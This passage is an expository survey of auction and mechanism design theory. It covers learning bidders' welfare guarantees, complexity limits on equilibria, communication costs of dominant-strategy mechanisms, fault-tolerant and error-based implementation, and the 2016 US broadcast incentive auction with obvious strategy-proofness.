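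A fixed bid wins an item only when its price is low, but the buyer in this comparison pays for the item every day, even when its price is high. Suppose the items in Nora's example cost 99 when they are out of reach. Each then costs 50 on average, so buying any of them every day would lose money. The best fixed bundle is therefore empty, with a utility of 0. Nora would satisfy the no-envy condition without ever bidding, although bids on A and B would have earned her 9 a day.

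This is an even more lenient standard for a sensible bidder than the advice for posted prices. But it is only a minimum, so Nora would also meet it if she discovered the bids on A and B. Her passivity also reduces welfare only a little compared with the total, because on the days when A costs 99, somebody else has bid 99 for it, and under strong no-overbidding the winner's items are worth at least the winning bids.

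The general proof uses the same reasoning, applying the no-envy condition to each bidder's bundle in the best allocation and adding up the results. Total utility is then at least the optimal welfare minus the sum of the highest bids, apart from the learning error. Neither total utility nor the sum of those bids can exceed the welfare, so average welfare approaches at least half the optimum.

### Adding an imaginary day

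To build a no-envy learner, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis first suppose that the bidder chooses a bundle before seeing the prices and must then buy all of it. They then have the bidder bid on items separately, offering the supporting price given by an XOS oracle for each item in the bundle and 0 for everything else. The bidder loses an item in the bundle only if it costs at least its supporting price, so bidding this way never does worse than buying the whole bundle. If Nora chooses A, for example, she bids 10 on it and pays nothing when it costs 99.

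A natural rule is to choose the bundle that would have been best so far, which means answering a demand query at the average past prices. But this rule can fail badly. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 11 on the first day, then 0 and 20 on alternate days. The average past price is above 10 before each day at 0, so the buyer stays away, and below 10 before each day at 20, so the buyer buys. From the third day on, the buyer loses 10 every second day, although always buying would almost have broken even.

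The remedy is to add some randomness to the history. In each round, the bidder does the following:

1. Draw an imaginary price for every item from an exponential distribution with a mean of order $\sqrt T$.
2. Add these prices to the history as if they came from one more day, and compute the new averages.
3. Answer a demand query at the average prices.
4. Bid the supporting price of each item in the chosen bundle, and 0 on all other items.

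We can see why this works by comparing the bidder with a hypothetical one who follows the same rule but already knows today's prices and includes them in the average. Induction over the rounds shows that the hypothetical bidder does at least as well as the best fixed bundle, apart from a one-off loss due to the imaginary day. The real bidder nearly always chooses the same bundle as the hypothetical one, because one more day changes the total price of an item by a limited amount, while the imaginary prices vary over a range of order $\sqrt T$.

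With rival bids of at most $D$ and bundle values of at most $H$, the average shortfall is of order $m^2(D+H)/\sqrt T$. For ten items with $D = H = 10$, the constants in the proof bring the shortfall below 1 only after about 1.8 million rounds. A search advertiser might take part in that many auctions, but a firm buying radio licences never will. The bidder's valuation must also stay the same in every round, so winning an item today cannot reduce the need for one tomorrow.

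### Guarantees with and without oracles

For XOS bidders with demand and XOS oracles, average welfare in the second-price auction approaches half the optimum. Bidders with coverage valuations don't need oracles if they have an explicit list of what each item covers, but the guarantee falls to half of $1-1/e$, or about 32% of the optimum.

The algorithm for coverage valuations gives each item $j$ a number $x_j$ between 0 and 1 and includes the item in the bundle with probability $1-e^{-x_j}$. A mast operator, for instance, then reaches a given region with probability

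$$1 - \exp\Big(-\sum_j x_j\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the sites that reach the region. This function is concave, so the bidder can improve the numbers in small steps without getting stuck at a poor local maximum. After each round, the bidder raises $x_j$ if more of item $j$ would have added more value than it cost, and lowers it otherwise. The method loses value because even $x_j = 1$ includes the item only 63% of the time.

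Both methods also work in other simultaneous auctions, including the all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too.

| Simultaneous auction | XOS bidders with oracles | Coverage bidders without oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% | 32% |
| First-price | 63% | 40% |
| All-pay | 50% | 32% |

These figures are constants, while the best truthful posted-price guarantees for many submodular buyers still shrink as the number of items grows. But the comparison is uneven, because a posted-price sale happens once and gives buyers a reason to choose well whatever the others do. The figures for learners hold only over many rounds and only if every bidder runs a suitable algorithm. In the second-price auction, bidders must also not overbid.

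The main weakness of no-envy learning is that it relies on a demand oracle. Nora can easily answer a demand query by finding the item with the lowest average price and checking that it costs less than 10. No-envy learning therefore removes her computational problem, although no-regret learning is intractable for bidders like her. For submodular bidders in general, answering a demand query is NP-hard, so Daskalakis and Syrgkanis have reduced the learning problem to one that the bidder still cannot solve on every input.

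The simple rule of buying only at twice the price might be a substitute, but the proof for the imaginary day does not apply to it. The induction in that proof needs an exactly optimal bundle in every round, and with an approximate one the errors could accumulate. At fixed prices, the rule guarantees at least half the value of any bundle, minus the bundle's full price, which is the form of approximate no-envy that the welfare theorem allows. If learners could achieve this over time, the second-price auction would guarantee a quarter of the optimum.

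### How hard allocation limits equilibria

Better learning algorithms can improve the guarantees only up to a point. Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* shows that if finding a good allocation is hard, any simple auction has at least one bad equilibrium.

Suppose the best possible welfare in a sale is either 100 or at most 50, and there is in general no short proof of which. Suppose also that every equilibrium of some auction achieves more than half the optimum. Somebody could then guess an equilibrium, check that no bidder wants to deviate, and add up the welfare. A total above 50 would show that the optimum is 100, and a total of 50 or less would show that it is at most 50. The equilibrium would therefore be a short proof, which contradicts the first assumption.

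The argument requires equilibria that always exist, have short descriptions and are easy to check. Exact equilibria may involve random choices among exponentially many bids, so Roughgarden uses approximate ones. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each bidder picks at random from a fairly short list of bids. The length of this list grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible bids. With 50 items and 101 bid levels for each, there are about $10^{100}$ possible bids, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 231.

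Bidders can check an equilibrium by each privately comparing their utility with what a best response would give them. When the limit is on communication, the time this takes does not matter, so the resulting bounds need no assumption about P and NP. They apply to every simple auction, meaning one in which the number of possible bids is less than doubly exponential in $m$.

| Valuations | Upper limit for any simple auction | Simultaneous first-price auctions |
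|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| XOS | 63% | 63% |
| Submodular | 82% | 63% |

Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore have the best worst-case guarantees of any simple auction for subadditive and XOS bidders. For submodular bidders, Roughgarden leaves open whether another simple auction can beat 63%. The restriction to simple auctions is necessary because, as Roughgarden notes in his lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), equilibria can reach the full optimum if bidders report entire valuations, as they do under VCG.

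The 63% for XOS bidders who learn in first-price auctions matches the limit in the table, and learning could not guarantee more. A computer could run all the bidders' learning algorithms together and keep the best allocation they found, so a higher guarantee would let it divide the items better than is possible with so little communication.

When valuations have short descriptions, bidders can communicate them easily, so Roughgarden's limits depend on computation rather than communication. The checking step must then be fast, which requires that bidders can approximate their best-response utility in polynomial time. Under a standard complexity assumption, an auction that meets this condition cannot guarantee more in equilibrium than a polynomial-time allocation algorithm can. The limit does not apply if best responses are too hard to compute, as they are for many bidders in simultaneous auctions.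 But a designer can hardly rely on better equilibria that bidders have no practical way to find.

Roughgarden's bounds concern the worst approximate equilibrium, and exact equilibria could be better. He doubts that this matters, because known proofs of welfare guarantees cover both kinds almost equally well, and a guarantee that failed after a tiny error would be unconvincing. The bounds also need not apply to equilibria that do not always exist. In simultaneous first-price auctions, for example, equilibria without random bids always achieve optimal welfare, but they exist only for special valuations.

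## Auctions in which other bidders may act irrationally

Like the welfare guarantees for bidders who learn, truthfulness can depend on the other bidders following their prescribed strategies. Ron and colleagues explain that the others may have any valuations, as long as each acts consistently with one. In a dominant-strategy truthful mechanism, however, honesty is optimal even against bidders whose behaviour fits no valuation.

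The two standards coincide when bidders submit their full valuations in sealed envelopes, because any report they submit is one that an honest bidder with some valuation would have sent. They can differ when bidders see one another's messages before they act.

### A bid that triggers a reply

Dobzinski and colleagues show the difference with a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids in turn. Suppose Alice values the item at 8 and bids first. If Bob is honest, he bids his own value regardless of Alice's bid. But suppose Bob plans to bid 7 if Alice bids exactly 8, and 0 otherwise. The table gives Alice's utility.

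| Alice's bid | Bob honestly bids 7 | Bob honestly bids 0 | Bob reacts to her bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Alice cannot do better than bid 8 against either honest Bob, but she gains 7 by overbidding against the Bob who reacts. The auction is therefore truthful, though bidding honestly is not a dominant strategy.

Bob's plan may be reasonable. He loses the auction and pays nothing in both cases, so he can punish Alice for free. *Byzantine Game Theory* reports that several works study auctions with such spiteful bidders, who benefit from others' losses. If Bob values the item at 3 and bids just below Alice's bid whenever hers is higher than 3, she pays roughly her own bid, as in a first-price auction, so she should bid just over 3.

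With a single item, the seller can solve the problem by collecting sealed bids or by raising the price continuously until one bidder is left.

### Why commitment takes so much communication

A sealed report of a full valuation can be exponentially long in the number of items. Efficient auctions avoid this by asking only the questions that earlier answers make relevant, but each later question gives a bidder a chance to react.

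Suppose Alice and Bob compete for four identical units, and each additional unit is worth no more to them than the one before. Both first state what a second and a third unit would add. Alice honestly says 7 and 3, and Bob says 6 and 4, so the best allocation gives them two units each. Under VCG, Alice pays what her two units would have added for Bob. That is 4 for his third unit plus the value of his fourth, which the auctioneer now has to ask him for. Any answer from 0 to 4 is plausible, and his answer changes neither his own units nor his payment. If Bob says 4 after hearing "7 and 3" but would have said 0 after anything else, Alice pays 8. If she had said "7 and 2", she would have paid only 4 for the same two units.

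To protect Alice, the auction must make Bob commit to the value of his fourth unit before he hears her message. With $m$ units, almost any division might be the best, so he has to commit to almost every value at the start. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that a dominant-strategy mechanism that always finds the best division needs communication of order at least $m\log m$. A truthful mechanism can instead use binary search, which takes about 20 steps for a million units. For identical units, only exact optimality requires this much communication from a dominant-strategy mechanism. Dobzinski and colleagues also give one that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum with little communication.

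*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) found the first exponential gap between the two standards, but in an artificial setting. Dobzinski and colleagues then found one in ordinary combinatorial auctions. With gross substitutes valuations, VCG is truthful and finds the optimal allocation with polynomial communication, but any dominant-strategy mechanism that finds the optimal allocation needs exponential communication. They left open whether a good approximation would need less communication.

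### Qiu's bounds

Qiu's limit of about $1/m^{1/7}$ for gross substitutes valuations, where $m$ is the number of items, means that no constant fraction of the optimum can be guaranteed as $m$ grows. The limit applies to deterministic mechanisms in which honest bidders never end up with negative utility and the seller never pays a bidder. If such a mechanism may use up to $2^\gamma$ bits of communication, with $\gamma$ between $\log m$ and $m$, the guaranteed fraction is at most of order $(\gamma/m)^{1/7}$ for gross substitutes, $(\gamma/m)^{1/5}$ for XOS and $\gamma/m$ for general valuations. With polynomial communication, $\gamma$ is of order $\log m$, so these limits are about $1/m^{1/7}$, $1/m^{1/5}$ and $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

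| Valuations | Honest bidders | Upper limit with dominant strategies | Best known with dominant strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 100% | $(\log m/m)^{1/7}$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| XOS | 63% | $(\log m/m)^{1/5}$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| General | $1/\sqrt m$ | $\log m/m$ | $\log m/m$ |

Dobzinski and colleagues had already come close to this limit for general valuations, and Qiu's version matches a known mechanism up to a constant factor. A wide gap remains for the other two classes.

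The proof uses auctions that are easy with two rounds of messages but hard with one. The bidders form groups, and each bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles, some of which they value highly. Each group has one special bundle that does not overlap with the other groups' special bundles, and only one bidder in the group values it highly. The seller knows which bundles are special but not who wants them, and bidders know only which bundles they want. With two rounds, the seller could name each special bundle and ask who wants it. With one round of short messages, the seller can do little better than guess, and in a group of $\eta$ bidders a guess is right with probability $1/\eta$. For gross substitutes, Qiu can make the groups as large as $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$, which gives the bound.

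Requiring dominant strategies makes extra rounds nearly useless. As in the example with four units, the other bidders could turn hostile if a bidder sends one message and stay friendly if she sends another. Honesty can therefore remain optimal only if her first message already secures a good result, or if the others' first messages have already committed them. So the first messages must reveal who should get the special bundles, and a good dominant-strategy mechanism could be turned into a good one-round algorithm. Since no such algorithm exists, no such mechanism exists either.

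Dobzinski and colleagues used this argument for bidders who want a whole bundle or nothing, so any bidder with positive utility must have received a whole bundle. A bidder with gross substitutes valuations might instead profit from a small part of one. Qiu gets around this by secretly doubling some values. Suppose a bundle is worth either 10 or 20 to a bidder whose first message does not reveal which. The bidder never pays more than 10 for the bundle if it is worth 10, so a bidder who values it at 20 could pretend that it is worth 10 and make a profit of at least 10. The mechanism has to secure a similar profit for an honest bidder even if the others turn hostile, and a small part of the bundle would not be worth enough to provide it.

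These bounds have little bearing on auctions of realistic size. With the constants in the proof, the limit for gross substitutes is above 100% unless there are more than $10^{20}$ items. The proof also requires a range of values that exceeds $10^{150}$ with only ten items. It assumes, too, that all bidders see all messages. A trusted seller could keep one bidder's message from another, but Dobzinski and colleagues know of only one special case in which private messages help.

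Much less is known about the limits of mechanisms that are merely truthful. Ron and colleagues study three bidders, each of whom either has a subadditive valuation or wants one particular bundle. No deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee these bidders more than 36.6% of the optimum, compared with 50% if they are honest. This gap does not grow with the number of items.

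#### What randomization changes

A seller can also choose at random among deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms. Honesty is then optimal whichever mechanism is chosen. Each mechanism does badly for some valuations, but if they do badly for different valuations, their average performance can be good for all valuations. The randomized posted-price mechanisms that guarantee XOS buyers a fraction of order $1/(\log\log m)^2$ of the optimal welfare work this way.

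Qiu proves that even for two bidders with gross substitutes valuations, a randomized dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the optimum. The language model GPT 5.6 Pro largely generated the proof.

### When a few players may do anything

When honest bidding is a dominant strategy, Alice has a reason to bid honestly whatever Bob does. But if Bob overbids and wins an item that is worth more to Alice, welfare is still lost. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, uses such a case to argue that a mechanism should also produce the right outcome when some players make mistakes.

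In his model, up to $k$ of the $n$ players are faulty and may do anything. Nobody knows who they are. The players know one another's preferences, but the planner does not. A choice rule specifies which outcomes the planner wants for each set of preferences. Let $a^*$ be a list of recommended actions and $g$ the function that turns actions into an outcome. The list is a $k$-fault-tolerant equilibrium if every player $i$ weakly prefers the outcome on the left to the one on the right:

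$$g(a_i^*, a_M, a^*_{\text{rest}}) \succsim_i g(a_i, a_M, a^*_{\text{rest}})$$

for every alternative action $a_i$, every group $M$ of at most $k$ other players, and all actions $a_M$ of that group. With $k = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and with $k = n-1$ every player has a dominant strategy. To implement the choice rule, a mechanism must meet two requirements. Its fault-tolerant equilibria must produce exactly the outcomes that the planner wants, and the outcome must still be one of these after any $k$ players deviate.

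Eliaz proves that this is possible if there are at least three players, $k < n/2 - 1$, and the choice rule has two properties. The main one is $k$-monotonicity. Suppose the rule selects outcome $c$ under some preferences but not under others. Then there must be an outcome $b$ and a group of at least $k+1$ players such that everyone in the group considers $c$ at least as good as $b$ under the first preferences, and at least one of them prefers $b$ to $c$ under the second. The other property, no veto power, requires the rule to select any outcome that at least $n-1$ players rank first.

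The condition requires $k+1$ players because a group of that size must include someone who is not faulty. If a single player could change the outcome, the planner could not tell a real change in preferences from a mistake. A rule that always follows one player's wishes therefore fails for every positive $k$.

One of Eliaz's examples is the award of a prize, such as an apartment. Each player's first choice is to win it, their second is for it to go to the player who values it most, and their third is for nobody to get it rather than anyone else. With seven players, the mechanism can tolerate two faulty ones.

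1. If at least five players name Olga, she gets it.
2. If exactly four name her, she still gets it, unless the other three all name the same person outside their own group.
3. In most other cases, the planner keeps the apartment.

If the five players who are not faulty name Olga, the two faulty ones cannot change the result. If one of the five joined them, they could give the apartment to somebody else, but not to any of the three. The player who switched would therefore be worse off than if Olga had won.

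This protection depends on strong assumptions. Bidders in an auction rarely know one another's valuations, and losers may not care who wins. The planner must know $k$, and a mechanism designed for two faulty players may fail if everyone knows that there is at most one. Eliaz acknowledges that the mechanism may have other Nash equilibria with bad outcomes, but he considers them unlikely because players would have to predict one another's beliefs about the faulty players. Fault tolerance can also help rule out unwanted equilibria. In *Direct Implementation*, a simple mechanism may have several equilibria, but with at least five players who dislike telling white lies, only honest announcements are fault-tolerant.

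### When everyone makes small mistakes

Tumennasan (2011), in *To Err is Human*, assumes that all players make random errors when they evaluate their options. In the logit model, a player chooses action $j$, which has an expected utility of $u_j$, with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u_k}}.$$

Players are less likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoff more, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes of every kind. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also take into account that the others make such mistakes.

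Ana's choice between the two licences at prices of 4 and 3 shows how the formula works.

| Ana buys | Utility | Probability with λ = 1 | Probability with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 64% | 99.3% |
| Both | 2 | 24% | 0.7% |
| South | 1 | 9% | Less than 0.01% |
| Nothing | 0 | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

Tumennasan studies the limit as $\lambda$ tends to infinity, when mistakes almost disappear. A mechanism implements a choice rule if its limiting equilibria without random strategies produce exactly the outcomes the planner wants. The main condition, quasimonotonicity, requires that if the rule selects $a$ in one situation but not in another, some player strictly prefers $a$ to some alternative $b$ in the first situation and considers $b$ at least as good as $a$ in the second. The rule must also never select any player's worst outcome, so that a worse outcome is always available to punish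 a deviation. With at least three players, these conditions are sufficient if each player's worst outcomes are the same in every situation.

Suppose three neighbours are deciding what to do with a vacant plot. I adapted this setting from an abstract example by Tumennasan, in which the situations differ only in ties.

| | Pavel | Rosa | Sami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1: the planner wants a garden | Garden, then playground or parking equally, then nothing | Garden or playground equally, then parking, then nothing | Garden, playground, parking, nothing |
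| Situation 2: the planner accepts a garden or a playground | Garden, playground, parking, nothing | Playground, garden, parking, nothing | Garden, playground, parking, nothing |

No mechanism can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium. In situation 2, some equilibrium must lead to the playground, and nobody can gain by deviating from it. Situation 1 creates new ties but gives nobody a new reason to deviate, so the playground remains an equilibrium outcome there, although the planner no longer wants it.

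Random errors remove this equilibrium, so the playground is no longer a stable outcome. Tumennasan's mechanism lets Rosa ask for the garden instead, and Pavel for parking. These requests would make Rosa and Pavel worse off in situation 2 but not in situation 1, so players who make random errors do not reliably avoid the requests in situation 1.

### Which real mistakes each model fits

Dominant strategies protect honest bidders against every kind of behaviour, but much of that protection is unnecessary against ordinary mistakes. If Bob mistypes his bid in the auction with announced bids, his error does not depend on what Alice said, so honesty is still her best strategy. Honesty can hurt her when a rival reacts to particular messages, which looks more like spite or a threat than an accident. The extra communication is therefore easier to justify among firms that meet repeatedly than among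 strangers who might misread a form.

Fault tolerance suits accidents better, because it protects the outcome whatever the faulty players do. If 100 players each independently make a mistake 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake. A single deviation from a unanimous message can change the outcome in Tumennasan's mechanism, while Eliaz's condition allows up to 48 faulty players, far more than are likely. But fault tolerance fails if confusing instructions mislead most of the players at once. Designers of computer networks often combine the approaches. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) describes protocols that must work when a fixed share of participants behave arbitrarily, while giving the rest, who are rational, a reason to comply.

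Quantal response has the most experimental support of the three. Tumennasan cites studies of first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and coordination games whose results it helps to explain. But people depart from Nash equilibrium in these experiments, whereas the theorem concerns a limit in which they do not. In the model, mistakes are also rare only if they greatly reduce the payoff of the person who makes them. Buying both licences leaves Ana only 1 worse off, so it is her most likely mistake, even when it lowers welfare by 598. The model also treats a bidder typing 100 instead of 10 as almost impossible.

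Models that assume random errors or a small number of faulty players cannot describe a bias that everyone shares, such as failing to think ahead about future moves. Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral strong implementation*, discuss an example in which all the players have the same long-term goal but can each resist only a few temptations. A mechanism can help them reach the goal by giving each player control over only a few outcomes. This fails if the players can make agreements as a group, because together they control every outcome and face every temptation at once. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists a systematic theory of implementation for such behaviour among the field's main unsolved problems.

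## The United States broadcast incentive auction

Many people do not see that honesty is their best strategy, even when a mechanism is designed to make it so. Applicants in the match that assigns new doctors to American hospitals can almost never gain by ranking jobs in a false order, and the organizers advise them to rank honestly. Yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 17% of surveyed applicants said they had submitted a false ranking, and 23% of medical students submitted one in a paid experiment with the same algorithm.

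The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to deal with inexperienced players in 2016, when it bought broadcasting rights from television stations to resell the spectrum to mobile carriers. It handled the NP-complete part of the problem itself and used a descending-clock auction, in which each station sees a falling price and decides only whether to stay in or leave.

Carriers could not easily have bought the spectrum from the stations directly. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) explains that mobile internet needs large unbroken blocks of spectrum, so every station inside a block could have held out for an exorbitant price. A 2012 law removed this power by guaranteeing each station a channel, though not necessarily its current one. The FCC could then buy out some stations, move the rest closer together and sell the cleared block.

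### Why VCG was impractical

Under VCG, the FCC would have kept the most valuable set of stations that fit into the remaining channels. It would have paid each station that went off the air the amount by which the other stations' total value would fall if that station had to stay on. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues could not compute the most valuable set for about 1,400 stations even after several days (*Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, 2017). The FCC would also have had to solve a further optimization problem for every station it bought.

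Stopping these computations early would have distorted the payments, because each payment is the difference between two large totals. If each total can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the cost of buying $w$ stations can be wrong by up to $2w\varepsilon$. With 175 stations and errors of up to \$10 million in each total, the cost could be wrong by up to \$3.5 billion. An inexact allocation would also have given stations a reason to lie, as it does in other VCG-based mechanisms.

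### How the clock works

The economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal proposed the descending clock. Its base price starts at 900 and falls each round by 5% or by 9, whichever is larger, so it reaches zero after about 52 rounds. Each station's price is the base price multiplied by a fixed score. The score grows with the square root of the population the station reaches and the square root of the number of its interference constraints. The highest score is one million, so the highest opening offer is \$900 million.

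In each round, the auctioneer goes through the stations that are still in the auction:

1. The auctioneer checks whether the station could still have a channel alongside all the stations that have left.
2. If it could, the station sees a lower price and either accepts it or leaves for good. A station that leaves receives no money and continues to broadcast, perhaps on a different channel.
3. If it could not, the auctioneer freezes its price. The station goes off the air and receives the last price it accepted.

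Suppose three stations interfere with one another and only one channel is left. Alder is worth 500 to its owner as a broadcaster, Birch 300 and Cedar 100. All three have the same score, so they are offered the same price. The numbers are from *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025).

| Price | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
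| 600 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 500 | Leaves and takes the channel | Frozen, receives 500 | Frozen, receives 500 |

The FCC pays 1,000, and the owners give up two stations worth 400 to them, which is the lowest possible loss. VCG would have chosen the same stations and paid them the same amounts. Birch and Cedar only have to reveal that they would sell for 500, not their exact values.

### Checking that the stations still fit

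In the example, the check in the first step is trivial. For the whole country, it resembles colouring a map. Each station is a region, each channel is a colour, and stations that interfere need different colours. Some pairs must also avoid adjacent channels. The problem is NP-complete. The United States and Canada together had 2,990 stations and about 2.6 million interference constraints. One auction requires at least tens of thousands of checks, which must run in sequence because each result affects the next check.

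The auctioneer always has a valid assignment for the stations that have already left the auction, and only needs to add one more. In over 97% of the simulated checks in the main television band (UHF), the new station fitted into a free channel without moving any other station. For the rest, the FCC used SATFC, a program that Newman and colleagues built for the purpose. It translates the question into a logical formula with one variable for each combination of a station and a channel, and looks for values that make the formula true.

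To save time when adding a station, SATFC can change only the channels of that station's neighbours and leave the other assignments alone. It also stores earlier answers for reuse, because any subset of a set of stations that fits must also fit, and any set that contains a set that doesn't fit must also fail. The final version runs eight search algorithms in parallel. The team used another program to tune them on simulated auctions, which it could do because the interference constraints were public in advance.

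On 10,000 non-trivial problems, SATFC solved 88% within a second and 96% within its one-minute limit. The best of 20 standard solvers solved 80% within a minute.

If SATFC runs out of time, the auctioneer treats the station as if it does not fit and freezes its price. Stations that have already left the auction can still be given channels, because the last valid assignment has not changed. Honest play also remains optimal, because a station should accept any price above its value and refuse any price below it, regardless of why the offers stop. But the FCC may buy a station it did not need or pay too much for one.

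In 20 national simulations, Newman and colleagues replaced SATFC with a simple checker that never moves other stations. It solved 98.0% of all checks, including the easy ones, compared with 99.9% for SATFC. But the auctions cost 3.6 times as much on average, a difference of about \$5.1 billion. Such a small gap can raise costs this much because a few early failures can freeze many stations while prices are still high.

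### Obvious strategy-proofness

Honesty is a dominant strategy both in a second-price auction and for the owner of a single station in the clock auction, but it is much easier to recognize in the clock. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, makes this difference precise. Take a strategy $s$ and an alternative $s'$, and consider any point where they first prescribe different actions. The strategy $s$ is obviously dominant if, for every alternative and every such point,

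$$\min_{\text{others}} u(s) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{others}} u(s'),$$

where each side covers everything the other players might do from then on. The worst result of $s$ must be at least as good as the best result of $s'$. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy.

Suppose Birch is worth 300 to its owner, who is offered 400 for it. If the owner accepts and plans to leave at 300, the worst outcome is keeping a station worth 300. Leaving now gives the same 300, so it cannot be better. If the offer is 250, leaving guarantees 300, while accepting gives either a payment of at most 250 or, if the owner leaves later, the same 300. The owner need not consider the other stations or the software that checks the channels.

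Ana's second-price auction for the north licence fails this test. If she bids 9 for a licence worth 7 to her, she might win it for nothing and have a utility of 7. If she bids 7, she might lose and have a utility of 0. To see that 7 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a player can recognize it as dominant while knowing only which results may follow each of their own actions, and not how those results depend on what the others do. A second theorem shows that a choice rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism exactly when the organizer can carry it out through promises that each player can check from their own dealings with the organizer. In the broadcast auction, a station could not verify SATFC's answers or the other stations' decisions, but it could see whether its own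 price ever rose.

Li also shows that when each player either wins or loses, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction with a separate price for each player. The owner of a single station either sells it or keeps it, so a designer who wants obvious strategy-proofness for such owners has to use some kind of clock auction.

### Li's experiments

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in 36 fixed groups of four. Half the groups bid for a money prize in ten rounds of a second-price auction, and the other half in ten rounds of an ascending clock auction. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version of its auction, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by at least a random surcharge of up to \$3, and paid that bid plus the surcharge.

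In a third task, the groups divided four money prizes. In some groups, each player ranked the prizes, and a computer went through the players in order of priority, giving each the highest-ranked prize still available. In others, the players took turns picking a prize. Both versions have a dominant strategy, but it is obvious only when players pick in turn. In 2017, Li repeated this task with 404 new subjects, who played only once for prizes of up to \$15.

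For the auctions, the table shows the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For the prizes, it shows how many games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy.

| Task | Dominant but not obvious | Obviously dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
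| Auction with surcharge, rounds 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |
| Prizes, ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| Prizes, played once | 40% | 8% |

The errors in the ordinary second-price auction are large compared with the average profit of only about \$4 that a winner would have made against honest bidders. Standard versions of quantal response, the model in which players make costlier mistakes less often, do not explain the results, because in Li's simulations they predict larger errors in the clock auction than in the second-price auction.

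The difference appears in all three tasks, but the experiments don't show that removing the need for case-by-case reasoning causes it. Picking one prize in turn is also a smaller task than ranking four, and bidders in a clock auction answer one yes-or-no question at a time. The cause hardly matters for the FCC, because its auction removed the need for case-by-case reasoning and also kept each decision small. It matters more to a designer who wants to know whether another obviously strategy-proof mechanism would also reduce mistakes.

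### Players who can reason about a few others

In *Obvious Strategyproofness, Bounded Rationality and Approximation*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2022) define a range of standards between obvious strategy-proofness, which assumes that players cannot reason about cases at all, and ordinary dominance, which assumes that they can consider every case. With lookahead $k$, a player can consider each combination of actions by $k$ other players separately. For each combination, the worst result of honesty across the remaining players' possible actions must be at least as good as the best result of lying across those actions. With $n$ players, $k=0$ is Li's standard and $k=n-1$ is ordinary dominance.

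A mechanism for more capable players has to satisfy fewer conditions, so it may come closer to the optimum. Ferraioli and Ventre measure the gain in two problems. In the first, each player owns a machine whose speed is private, and the designer divides identical jobs among the machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. No mechanism with lookahead $k$ can guarantee a finishing time below $\tau$ times the shortest possible one, where

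$$n = \tau(\tau + k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4n}-k}{2}.$$

Suppose there are 100 machines and 100 jobs, and $k=0$. To guarantee a finishing time less than ten times the shortest possible, the mechanism must refuse work to each of the first 90 machines whose owners report that they are very slow. If such machines might get jobs, the pay would have to cover a very slow machine's costs, so the owner of a faster machine, who might get nothing by being honest, would also claim that it is very slow. But if all the machines really are very slow, the last ten must do ten jobs each, and the work takes ten times as long as necessary.

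In the second problem, the designer places a facility on a line to minimize its total distance to the players, whose locations are private. When $k$ is less than about half of $n$, no mechanism can guarantee a total below $(n-k-1)/(k+1)$ times the minimum. The table shows both limits for 100 players as ratios to the optimum, so lower is better.

| Lookahead $k$ | Finishing time | Total distance |
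|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 49 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 48 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

Ferraioli and Ventre conclude that slightly better reasoning ability helps little. This is convincing for the machines, where players have to consider 15 others before the limit falls from 10 to 5. They also give a mechanism that comes within a constant factor of the limit if each machine has only three possible speeds and there are enough jobs. It uses a descending auction to exclude the slowest machines and an ascending one to find the fastest. For the facility, considering just one other player halves the limit, although they give no mechanism that achieves this improvement. In both problems, keeping the ratio constant as $n$ grows requires players to reason about a fixed share of the others, which is demanding for people.

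### What the auction achieved

The FCC did not know in advance how much spectrum the carriers would pay for. It therefore alternated between buying from stations and selling to carriers, and lowered its target for how much to buy until the sale covered the cost. Doraszelski and colleagues report the figures for each stage.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Carriers' offer |
|---|---|---|---|
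| 1 | 126 MHz | \$86.4 billion | \$23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | \$54.6 billion | \$21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | \$40.3 billion | \$19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | \$10.1 billion | \$19.6 billion |

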